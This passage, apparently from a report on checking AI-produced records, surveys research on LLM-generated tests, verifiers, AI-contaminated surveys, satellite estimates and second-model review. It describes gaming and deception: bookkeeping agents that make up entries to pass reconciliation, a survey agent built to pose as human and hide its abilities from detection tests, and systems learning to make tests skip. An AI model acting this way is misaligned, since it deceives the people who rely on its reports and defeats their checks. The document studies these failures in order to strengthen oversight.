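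None of the six was among the strongest models by the autumn of 2026, and the documents were cleaner than real ones.

### The test-oracle problem

Researchers can measure the same problem better in software testing, because they can plant a bug in a program and count how many tests catch it. A test runs the program on some input and compares the output with an expected result. The source of the expected result is called a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one is called the test-oracle problem.

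Suppose the placement programme's contract entitles an employer to $500 for each person who stays for at least 90 days, but the code pays only for *more than* 90 days. A tester who reads the contract will expect $500 at 90 days and find the bug when the code pays nothing. If the tester reads only the code, they will see that it pays nothing at 90 days and write down $0 as the expected result, so the test will pass even though the contract requires $500. If someone later corrects the code, that test will fail, wrongly suggesting that the correction introduced a bug.

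Tests like this are still useful as regression tests, which warn developers when a change alters behaviour they wanted to keep. Older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop took their expected results from the program's current output, which is reasonable if the program is already right.

Language models might do better because they can also read comments, function names and written requirements. Early results were mixed. Konstantinou and colleagues found that the models' expected results tended to match what the program actually did, although their tests had more potential to find faults than EvoSuite's. In a follow-up, fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when the models wrote their tests from faulty code. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), Huang and colleagues found that models given buggy code still wrote some tests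 that exposed the bug, but far fewer than models given the correct version.

### Tests that protect a bug

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed such tests through the later history of three widely used Python projects (SciPy, pandas and Qiskit). They planted bugs in the code changed by 145 past updates, keeping only bugs that the project's own tests missed and that a model could catch when it saw the correct and faulty versions side by side. A model then wrote tests for each change after seeing the old code and the faulty new version, but not the correct new version.

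The researchers ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code. A test revealed the bug if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct code, and enforced the bug if it did the opposite. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the bug and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest passed on both versions or failed on both, so they did not distinguish the faulty code from the correct code.

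Existing test generators would do worse than these figures suggest. They are designed on the assumption that the code is right, and they rewrite or discard any new test that fails. Tests that reveal a bug have to fail on the buggy code, so this rule removes all of them. Charoosaei and colleagues could count bug-revealing tests only because they kept tests that still failed after six rounds of revision.

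After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. When the researchers combined bugs from many changes in one codebase, generated tests still protected 83% to 92% of the bugs at the end, while the projects' own tests detected 14% to 30%. The bugs were artificial, and the experiment imitates a developer who accepts every test unread. A developer who read the tests might have caught some of the false expectations.

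Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is a common measure of a test suite's quality, but it doesn't solve this problem. The $0 test runs the faulty line, so it raises coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* found that coverage was a poor guide to bug detection when models wrote the tests from buggy code, but not when they wrote them from correct code.

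A test suite can also miss the same cases the program misses. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) shows a model-written function that splits a sum of money among several people. Asked to split it among zero people, the function should report an error, but it returns an empty list. A tester with no list of rules tends not to try zero people, so the tests pass. Listing the rules before writing any tests identifies the missing case.

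Written requirements can make a model's expected test results less likely to repeat a program's faults. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) took ten real bugs in a Java library, wrote a business requirement for each, and had five models generate the expected results. These agreed more with the requirement than with the program. The sample is small, and the researchers derived each requirement by comparing the buggy code with its fix, so they already knew which behaviour mattered. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also has the model write expected results from the task description, because there is evidence that seeing the faulty code biases them.

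### Verifiers that reject good work

*VerifierBench* measured how reliable checking programs are when agents write them from a task's instructions, before seeing the solutions to be judged. It covers 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or repairing software. The researchers ran the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions, including correct ones that took an unusual approach and deliberate attempts to cheat.

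Across 19 models, the programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. They accepted 0.8% to 13.6% of the attempts to cheat. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. If three quarters of the solutions are valid, a pass from a verifier with those rates lowers the chance that a solution is invalid from 25% to about 2.6%.

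These verifiers were therefore more likely to fail good work than to pass bad work. Most of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. In a separate run with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs did this, depending on the settings. A verifier that rejects everything is still a risk, because someone who needs the work done will loosen it, and the easiest way is to adjust it until it accepts the solution they already have.

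The agents had been able to test their programs before submitting them. The researchers studied 16 faulty programs to see why testing had not caught the faults. In eight cases, the agent had tested its program only with solutions that the fault did not affect. For instance, one program wrongly rejected changes to certain files, but the agent's sample solution changed a different file. In the other eight, no solution the agent believed correct had fully passed, and the agent submitted the program anyway. The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each mistake is.

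### Inherited mistakes and selection

The $0 test and the $1,200 plug can look alike from outside, since a false record passes its check in both cases. In the $0 test, the tester inherited a misunderstanding by taking its expected answer from the code. The mistake was there from the first run, and more runs would not change it. Giving the tester the contract could fix it.

Plugs, which are unsupported entries that make accounts balance, can spread through selection without any misunderstanding. Suppose a company uses 100 bookkeeping agents. Eighty of them leave a difference open when they can't explain it, and so pass the monthly reconciliation 70% of the time. The other 20 plug every gap and always pass. Each month the company shuts down the agents that fail. After six months, about nine of the 80 remain, along with all 20 that use plugs, so plug users make up 68% of the surviving agents.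 The manager may believe that the bookkeeping has improved, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

Training can do the same thing inside a single model, because it makes rewarded behavior more frequent. If plugs pass as often as honest reconciliations and take less work, training on passes does not favor the honest ones.

A system can also choose which checks to keep based on their results, as test generators do when they discard every test that fails. A better model would not help unless that rule changed.

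A check that played no part in the selection can help distinguish an inherited misunderstanding from the effects of selection. If the misunderstanding was inherited, results on this independent check are poor from the start. With selection, the pass rate rises over time on the check used to select, but stays flat or falls on the independent one. Both can happen at once, as when a model bases its expected results on faulty code and the generator then keeps only the tests that pass.

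When a test fails, a developer normally checks whether the test or the program is wrong. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents struggle to write strong test suites from specifications, includes instructions for sorting such failures. The test may demand something that the specification doesn't require, the specification may be incomplete or misleading, or the test may not have run properly. There is no category for errors in the program, because the benchmark treats its reference program as correct. An ordinary company has no program it can assume is correct, so an agent that sorted failures this way would attribute the bugs that the tests were meant to find to other causes.

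### When a fixed test escapes the problem

Ghanem largely accepts that fixed, deterministic tests don't have this weakness of checks made by language models. Such a test gives the same answer each time, has learned nothing from the system's training data, and its result can't be changed by a persuasive excuse. A tool that detects memory errors does not rely on a language model's assumptions about memory, and a mathematical proof that an operating system meets its specification doesn't depend on its authors' intuition. The weakness of these tools, he says, is their limited coverage. A tool that looks for crashes will not detect a payment rule that is wrong by one day, and a proof shows only that the system meets its specification, given assumptions about things like the hardware.

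A deterministic test can also check the wrong thing. The rule that debits must equal credits is deterministic, but the plug entry satisfies it. The ledger program in FinBalance was deterministic too, but when it compared Grok-4.3's balance sheet with Grok-4.3's entries, it could not reveal a transaction missing from both.

Some fixed tests contain bugs. *VerifierBench* started with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and removed 45 because of faults in the original answer keys or checking programs. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, a web page passed a security test if the browser failed to start, because no warning had appeared. In three more, a solution that changed nothing could get full marks. These tests gave repeatable answers that were sometimes wrong, and a system trained to pass them could have learned to make tests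 skip.

A fixed test avoids the problem if someone derives it from the requirement, without copying the program's behaviour, and confirms that it fails on a known wrong answer. The system under test must also be unable to edit the test, its input data or the report of its result. Even then, a system that gets many attempts at a known test can learn to pass it in ways its author didn't foresee.

In the placement programme, a short script could meet these conditions. It would look up the identity numbers of the people reported as placed in wage records that the state supplies directly to the board, and count those with pay from the named employer in the following quarter. The board would write the script before the year's results came in and test it on a few invented names, which should fail. The placement system could still get false entries past the script by colluding with an employer, but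 not by rewriting its own ledger.

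## Outside datasets and summaries that contain AI output

The state wage records in that script have a known history, from the employer to the state to the board. Most outside information has a less complete history, and some of it contains AI output that the buyer doesn't know about.

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. The term "third-party" identifies the supplier of the data but not the method used to produce it. The same research company could sell the board a file of payroll entries, a survey in which chatbots wrote some of the answers, or a model's estimate that draws on news about the programme, and all three would be third-party data. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes this problem for satellite data. Ready-made datasets are more useful because anyone can download them, but their users are further from the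 people who made them and may not understand the errors they contain.

### Human answers that AI wrote

People who doubt an AI system often compare its judgments with human ones, which are cheapest to buy in bulk online. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) became the best-known marketplace for this work, where people earn small sums for labelling pictures, summarising texts or answering surveys. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) pointed out in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that the comparison loses much of its value if the workers get their answers from a language model.

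They tested this about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid 44 MTurk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words, and got 46 different summaries. They also trained a small model to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts from ones that workers had written for a study published in 2019. It was right on 99% of the examples held back from training. The model gave 21 of the 46 new summaries at least a 50% probability of being synthetic, and 15 of them at least 98%. The researchers therefore estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

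Keystroke records supported the estimate. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the model classified all five as human at the stricter threshold. Of 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the original abstract, it classified ten as synthetic. But the sample was small, and chatbots are good at summarising, which people find tedious, so the rate may not apply to other online work.

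In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a more typical survey, with multiple-choice and open questions about drones and privacy. In July and August 2025, they recorded how 250 people typed, pasted and switched between browser tabs while answering. Suspected AI use ranged from under 10% of participants on Prolific, another recruitment platform, to over 80% on MTurk. When the researchers asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, data quality fell.

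Xu and Malkin could not confirm which respondents had used AI, or distinguish those who had a chatbot fix their grammar from those who let it make up their answers. Fixing grammar is mostly harmless, but a made-up answer contains no information about the respondent.

Checking participants' identities doesn't keep AI output out of a dataset, because an ID check shows who owns an account, not who wrote an answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* quotes Prolific's promise of "100% human, ID-checked participants" and reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This suggests that some of them used AI, although people also copy and paste for other reasons.

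### AI agents that take surveys

An AI agent can also complete a whole survey by itself. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one built with OpenAI's o4-mini. For each run, the program gave the model a persona with an age, income, education, political party and home state, and kept its earlier answers in memory so that later ones would be consistent. Another part of the program read the survey page and entered the answers with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

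Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. To detect AI, some surveys also include tasks that are easy for a language model but not for a person, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent concealed its abilities by declining 97.7% of these.

The agent could also often guess a study's purpose. When Westwood replicated a well-known experiment on support for military strikes, the agent identified the purpose in 84.7% of trials with one version of the question and 96.3% with the other. This ability could make a survey circular if the board's questions reveal that it hopes to confirm the placement figures, because an AI respondent could then give the expected answer.

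The experiment showed what an agent could do, not how many agents were taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up an account on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood did not release his code. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

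Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suspect that bots have also reached experiments that measure reaction times. They tested 39 participants on Prolific and found several whose response times looked like simulated data. This is weak evidence, because looking like simulated data doesn't show that an AI produced the responses.

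The best estimate of how common AI agents are among online survey respondents comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, several kinds of AI agent, and respondents on seven online platforms. Some tests were useless because many of the people failed them. The five best included measures of typing speed and rhythm, questions that are too hard for most people, and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

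Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, as did every commercial agent with simple instructions. Failure rates among respondents on the platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, agents would make up about 3.7% of respondents on Prolific and 40% on MTurk. The true Prolific figure might be zero, since its failure rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. Some human respondents may also have failed because they looked up or pasted answers.

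Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific funded. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. In an earlier trial, it correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and all 124 completed by people. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test the detector.

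| Study | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries | 33–46% | not tested |
| Xu and Malkin, suspected AI help with open answers | over 80% | under 10% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues, failed at least one of five tests | 41% | 6–20% |
| Prolific's study, flagged by its detector | about 16% | under 1% |

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Xu and Malkin looked for any AI help with an open answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers. Every study that compared MTurk with other platforms found it the worst. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

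A buyer of survey data therefore has reason to ask which platform it came from, though a clean platform may not stay clean. Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert to build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and the tests never detected it. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, don't find the high cost and slow pace very reassuring, because AI agents are quickly getting cheaper. They add that publishing a test shows operators which behaviour to avoid, and that removing the agents it catches leaves the ones it misses. The same kind of selection let the bookkeeping agents with made-up entries survive.

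Most researchers have less evidence of AI use than Zhang's tests provide. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from people, including 44 who had noticed AI use. Of those 44, 63.6% mentioned an AI-like writing style as a sign, and only 11.4% had used detection software.

### What AI answers do to a check

AI answers can change a survey's result. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The average for all MTurk respondents was 2.33, well above the 0.86 from people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person result.

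Now suppose the placement board pays online workers to read case notes and decide whether each person really started work. Workers who do the job themselves accept 95% of the true placements and 20% of the false ones. An AI model also accepts 95% of the true ones, but it misreads the contract in the same way as the placement system and accepts 60% of the false ones. If 40% of the judgments secretly come from that model, the workers as a group accept

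0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60% = 36%

of the false placements. If a quarter of all the entries are false to begin with, the chance that an accepted entry is false is 11.2%, instead of 6.6% with human judgments alone. The board would see no sign of this in the acceptance rate for true placements, which is the same in both cases.

The example also shows why fluent answers offer little protection. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that when people ask a model what to answer, and not just how to phrase it, their answers can look human but carry the model's distortions. A person with a verified identity could then pass on the same error that the board hired people to catch.

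### Datasets made of estimates

Some datasets consist of AI output. Household surveys are expensive, so researchers train models on surveyed villages to predict a village's wealth from satellite images, then use the models to estimate wealth in the villages that weren't surveyed. These estimates can be accurate overall and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a particular programme.

One reason is that models hedge. If a model has seen thousands of places with a wealth score near 70 and only one with a score of 80, it will tend to predict less than 80 for a place that looks like the exception. Predictions therefore lie closer together than the true values, and poor places look richer and rich places poorer than they are. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe this with a straight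 line:

predicted value = *k* × true value + *m* + *e*,

where *k* lies between 0 and 1, *m* is a constant and *e* is an error that averages zero. If a programme raises the true value by τ on average, the map will show an average gain of *k*τ. With *k* at 0.7, a real gain of 10 points looks like 7. An evaluator who knows *k* can divide by it and get 10 again.

This correction assumes that *e* has nothing to do with the programme. If the errors differ between places with and without the programme, the map shows

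*k*τ + δ,

where δ is the average error in programme villages minus the average error elsewhere. Suppose a map estimates household income on a scale from 0 to 100, partly from the number of metal roofs. One programme raises incomes by 10 points in the usual way, and people spend some of the money on their homes. Another hands out free metal roofs and has no effect on income. A third helps people to earn 10 points more, but they put all of it into savings that a satellite can't see.

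| Programme | True gain | Gain on the map | After dividing by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises and homes improve as usual | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Free metal roofs, no change in income | 0 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Income rises, but nothing visible changes | 10 | 0 | 0 |

For the free roofs, δ is 5, and dividing by 0.7 increases the error. For the savings, δ is −7 and cancels the whole visible effect. Choosing the villages at random doesn't help, because the roofs appear only in the villages that receive the programme.

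A good accuracy score for the whole map wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the free roofs go to 200 of 20,000 villages, an error of 5 points in each of those 200 villages changes the map's average error by only 0.05 points. Pettersson and colleagues note that the best wealth maps explain nearly 80% of the variation between places, but that even a high score doesn't rule out a biased estimate of a programme's effect.

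Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2023), in *Parameter Recovery Using Remotely Sensed Variables*, measured how much such errors matter in practice. They collected satellite-based measurements and direct observations of several variables for the same places across the mainland United States, then ran the same statistical analyses on both. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but more than three quarters of the intervals from the satellite data did not contain the value obtained from the direct observations.

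A bias of about 2.6 standard errors is enough to make a confidence interval miss the true value three times out of four, even if the interval's width is calculated correctly. More data can make this worse, because the interval gets narrower while the bias stays the same. Proctor and colleagues found that the satellite data also distorted the standard errors.

They attribute the bias partly to random noise and partly to errors with a pattern, which are common in machine-learning estimates. Some patterns are unavoidable. A map that can label land only as forest or not forest can be wrong about real forest in only one direction. In a later version of the paper, Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026) reanalysed four earlier studies and found that the bias was especially large when a study used the satellite estimate to explain an outcome rather than as the outcome itself. A standard method for filling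 in missing data can reduce the bias.

The vendor's employment estimate in the placement example would have the same fault if the placement system updated applicants' online profiles. The vendor could still truthfully tell the board that its figures closely match national statistics, because the few towns where the programme operates hardly affect the national total.

### AI pages that other AI systems cite

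An AI research agent that looks for confirmation online may find pages that other AI systems wrote. Suppose the placement programme issues a press release, and AI tools at news and careers sites turn it into eight articles. Two reporters each phone employers and write an article that disputes the figures. An agent that reads three of the ten articles at random has a 47% chance of seeing only rewrites of the press release. If AI tools produce ten more rewrites, the chance rises to 72%. An agent that saw only rewrites would report that three sources agree, and if it published its findings, the next agent could count them as another source.

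An agent could discover that the articles share an origin if each one linked to the press release. If rewriting has removed the links, the articles look like separate confirmations. *Scientific slop*, a paper about AI-written research in genomics, calls this loss of provenance "epistemic blurring". It warns that this does damage even when the claims are accurate, because readers can no longer tell where the claims came from. A reader can't tell, for instance, whether five papers report five experiments or one.

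According to *Scientific slop*, integrity specialists have identified hundreds of published articles with signs of undisclosed AI use, and some publishers have deleted telltale AI phrases without a transparent correction notice. These deletions remove clues that might have led a reader, or another AI system, to question the rest of the article. The number of articles doesn't show how many contain errors or how often AI systems cite them.

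*Scientific slop* observes that lawyers can usually detect a made-up court case because real cases are in a closed, indexed collection. An invented link between a gene and a disease is harder to catch, since a link that appears in no database might be new.

The website of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, has a web version of its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that an AI tool converted from a PDF. A notice at the top warns that nobody has verified the conversion, that it may contain errors or omissions, and that the PDF is the official version. In a passage about software components, one sentence breaks off after the words "risks to system", and a complete version follows. A reader would have to check the PDF to find out whether the AI tool caused this. The error is harmless because it is obvious, but a reader could easily overlook a missing "not".

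The notice is more helpful than most because it explains how the copy was made and where to find the original. But it appears only at the top of a long page, so an AI system that retrieves a paragraph from further down could quote it as the FRC's words without the warning.

### How a summary can turn a fail into a pass

Unlike a conversion, a summary has to leave out most of the original's words. Suppose the board will accept the year's results only if payroll records confirm at least 95% of a random sample of 600 placements. The reconciling agent finds payroll files for 490 of the 600, and 480 of these confirm the placement. In its full report, the agent gives a match rate of 98% and explains on page seven that this excludes 110 people for whom it found no file. The AI summarizing the report for the board omits the exclusion and writes that payroll records confirmed 98% of the sampled placements.

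| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate in the report | 480 of 490 | 98% |
| Confirmed share of the sample | 480 of 600 | 80% |
| Share placed if all 110 missing people also started work | 590 of 600 | 98.3% |

Only 80% of the sample is confirmed, so the check fails, but the board reads "98%" and passes it. The summary contains no invented number, and a reviewer who searched the report for "98%" would find it. If the payroll files are right, the true share of placements in the sample could be anywhere from 80% to 98.3%, but the board could have learned this only from the sentence that the summary left out.

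An AI can drop the exception without any motive to do so. The FRC's guidance gives the example of a tool that is told only to summarise a complex document. The tool may shorten every part by a similar amount, although some parts matter much more to the audit. One sentence about missing files in a ten-page report could easily disappear this way.

Models can misstate a record even when they summarise their own work. In the FinBalance experiment, several models often reported balance sheets that didn't match their own journal entries. The balance sheets contained totals rather than prose, so the results can't show how often a written summary omits an exception.

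Each further summary can lose the exception. If each one keeps it 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that it remains after three summaries and a 59% chance after five. People lose information in this way too. Veselovsky and colleagues took their abstracts from an experiment on the "telephone effect", in which workers summarised earlier workers' summaries, producing eight shorter and shorter versions of each abstract.

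Asking for a second AI summary and comparing the two may not help much. Veselovsky and colleagues' detector worked so well partly because ChatGPT's summaries lacked variety, and two similar summaries could easily omit the same exception. It would be safer for the board to require every summary to follow a fixed form that gives the sample size and the numbers confirmed, contradicted and not found. Here those are 600, 480, 10 and 110, and a simple program can verify that the last three add up to the first. This check would not catch a summary that put some of the 110 people in the wrong category, but if a summary left them out, the totals would not match.

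### What labels and data records can show

Labels on AI output would make several of these problems easier to manage, but they depend on whoever applies them. When Xu and Malkin tried survey-taking agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. Westwood, by contrast, instructed his agent to pass as a person. Given a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

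Professional bodies can make honest disclosure easier. The American Association for Public Opinion Research developed a disclosure tool alongside its task force's report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). But a survey firm can't disclose AI use by respondents that it doesn't know about, and a firm that wants to hide its own use can leave the form blank. Incomplete disclosure leaves AI output among the unlabelled material. If AI wrote 30% of the documents in a collection and only half of those are labelled as AI-written, about 18% of the unlabelled documents are also AI-written.

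Watermarks are meant to avoid this dependence on honesty by marking the text itself. As a language model writes, the developer's software slightly raises the odds of certain words, and a detector later counts how often they occur. Suppose ordinary text uses the favoured words half the time and marked text uses them 65% of the time. A marked passage of 200 words would contain about 130 of them instead of about 100. Fewer than one in ten thousand ordinary passages of that length would contain that many by chance. A marked survey answer of 20 words would contain about 13 instead of 10, and about 13% of ordinary answers of that length would contain at least 13.

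AI output carries a watermark only if the developer adds one, and rewriting can weaken it. A watermark can't mark a tick in a multiple-choice box or a single number in a dataset. Finding one doesn't prove that the content is false, because the writer may have used AI only to correct the spelling. If there is no watermark, the board has to rely on signs such as writing style and typing speed.

Lineage records cover more of the process by listing a dataset's sources, each change people or software made to it, and the version of any model involved. A good record for the vendor's employment estimate would separate observed values from predicted ones and show whether the model used news about the placement programme. The board could then ask for an estimate made without that news, or compare only the observed values with the ledger.

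However, the record starts when data enter the system, so for a survey answer it might give the platform, the account and the time, but not who came up with the answer. And if the placement system keeps the record of its own data, the board still has to trust the system it wants to check.

A complete and accurate lineage record can still fail to reveal a shared error. Pettersson and colleagues propose that one team should make a wealth map and many other teams use it to evaluate programmes, with no communication between them. Nobody could then adjust the map to favour a programme, and the lineage record would show that no programme data had gone into it. But the map would still register free roofs as higher incomes, and the board would find out only if someone asked a sample of the villagers what they earn.

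## When a second AI system counts as an independent check

The placement board can't phone 100,000 people, so an AI system will probably do most of its checking. The board still chooses which system to use and what information it receives. It could have the placement system review its own work, open a new session of the same model, or buy a model from another developer. These options differ in how much the check has in common with the report, so independence between AI systems is a matter of degree.

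Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, divides it into four dimensions and treats each as either present or absent.

| Dimension | The reviewer has it if | A placement review without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | It has not seen the conversation that produced the work | The placement system reviews a case note in the session where it wrote the note |
| Time | It reviews the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds | The reviewer rereads a note that it has already approved |
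| Structure | It does not work under the system it reviews | The placement system starts the reviewing agent and gives it instructions |
| Model | It is a different model, usually from another developer | One model writes the notes and reviews them |

A reviewer can have one of these without the others. For example, another company's model may still adopt the first system's reasoning if it reads the whole conversation behind a case note.

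Song treats whether the reviewer sees the original request as a separate question. Withholding the request forces the reviewer to judge the work on its own merits, which might expose mistakes that a comparison with the request would miss. But a reviewer that never saw the placement contract could not know that a placement means a person who has started work.

None of the four dimensions covers evidence independence. A reviewer could satisfy all four and still receive only the placement system's case notes.

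### Song's experiment

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean for the experiment: ten each of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted 150 errors, five per piece, such as false statements, contradictions and missing functions. Reviewers looked for the errors in 900 sessions, three per piece under each of ten conditions. Claude was the reviewer in four conditions. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request.

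Song scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that were planted ones) with recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A reviewer that reports ten errors, including three of the five planted ones, has a precision of 30%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 40%. The measure is harsh because a genuine error that nobody planted counts as a false alarm. The table shows eight of the ten conditions.

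| Reviewer | What it saw | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Work and request | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 32.1% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude, new session | Work only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work and request | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude, as a sub-agent in a new session | Work and request | 23.8% | 21.8% |
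| Claude, same session, second pass | Whole conversation | 21.7% | 22.7% |

Opening a new session raised Claude's score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the second pass differed significantly from the new session, and it scored worse. GPT-5.4's lead over the new session was not significant, although the experiment can't show that the two are equal. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a different model didn't help when that model was a weak reviewer.

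The results differed between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. On the tutorials, all six conditions with an outside model scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, and all four with Claude scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. On code, a new session of Claude scored highest, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4, which found slightly more of the errors but raised more false alarms. Song suggests that a model may understand its own programming habits better than an outside model does, but did not test this explanation or whether the differences between categories were statistically significant. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the placement board has some reason to try another developer's model on the case notes, but less reason to expect a gain from using one to review the script that matches payroll records.

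Pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 caught more errors than using Claude twice, but this may be because GPT-5.4 is a good reviewer rather than because it is a different model. One review by a new session of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two new sessions of Claude found 64, a statistically significant difference. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. They found 76 errors, against 82 for the mixed pair, on the 29 pieces for which Song had complete data, and that gap could be chance.

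The two models in the mixed pair were still far from independent. Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were the same. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have shared about 24 and both missed about 54, but they both missed 65. Some of the planted errors were probably hard for any reviewer, which is enough to produce such an overlap, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for ordinary software. Anyone who accepted whatever neither model flagged would have missed 43% of the planted errors.

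An outside model also introduces its own errors. Song sorted the outside models' 1,995 false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 of them to gaps in the reviewer's training. Of these, 136 flagged a feature or tool connected with the first model as nonexistent. In the placement programme, a reviewer with outdated information about local employers could reject true placements in the same way.

The paper has one author, and its data has several problems that could affect the comparison between Claude and the outside models. The scoring program looked for words from a Korean description of each error, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run of new sessions were in English. The program may have missed correct findings in those reviews, which would exaggerate the gain from adding GPT-5.4. Claude also planted the errors, and nobody knows whether that made them easier or harder for Claude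 to find.

Another weakness is that the evidence on how well Claude reviews its own work comes from files that Claude wrote. The session of Claude that managed the work also wrote up the results, and it did not keep the reviewers' original output. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song could not confirm that a reviewer had produced them, and excluded the run. Song calls the remaining records of this kind unverified.

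### Tam's ranking

In *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, Tam (2026) ranks checks by strength for national statistical offices, which increasingly let AI write the code for new survey methods. Tam worries that a method and its test may share an error.

The weakest check in the ranking is a new session of the same AI system that has not seen the first session's reasoning. It can catch slips that rereading would also catch, but not mistakes that the model tends to make every time. A model from another provider or family is a stronger check because it doesn't share all of the first model's blind spots, though studies of correlated errors suggest that it will share many. The strongest check comes from outside AI, such as a human reviewer who took no part in the development, real data with a known answer, or a benchmark that reaches the same target with a different language, software library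 or algorithm. Tam requires at least the middle level before an office adopts a method.

The three examples of the strongest check differ in strength. A second program in another language can repeat a misreading of the method, and a human who reads only AI-written notes depends on their accuracy. Real data with a known answer would expose errors of both kinds.

Tam applied the ranking to his own work and found that his checks reached different levels. He had directed an AI assistant to build a method that finds the smallest survey sample that still gives sufficiently precise results. The method reduces the sample needed by using information from other regions in each region's estimate.

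| Step | What Tam compared it with | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the AI-written R code | The written method, as read by a separate session of the same class of assistant | Weakest |
| Test on real records | An extract from the 2021 Australian Census, in which the right answers were known | Strongest |
| Target for regional precision | A reliability cut-off published by the Australian Bureau of Statistics | Outside benchmark, adopted after a failed test |
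| Test of a correction to the method | New random samples and a second program, written in Python | An attempt at the strongest |

Tam acknowledges that the code review fell below his own minimum. He also repeated the original simulation in a new R session, which guards against a lucky first run but would not catch a mistake in the method.

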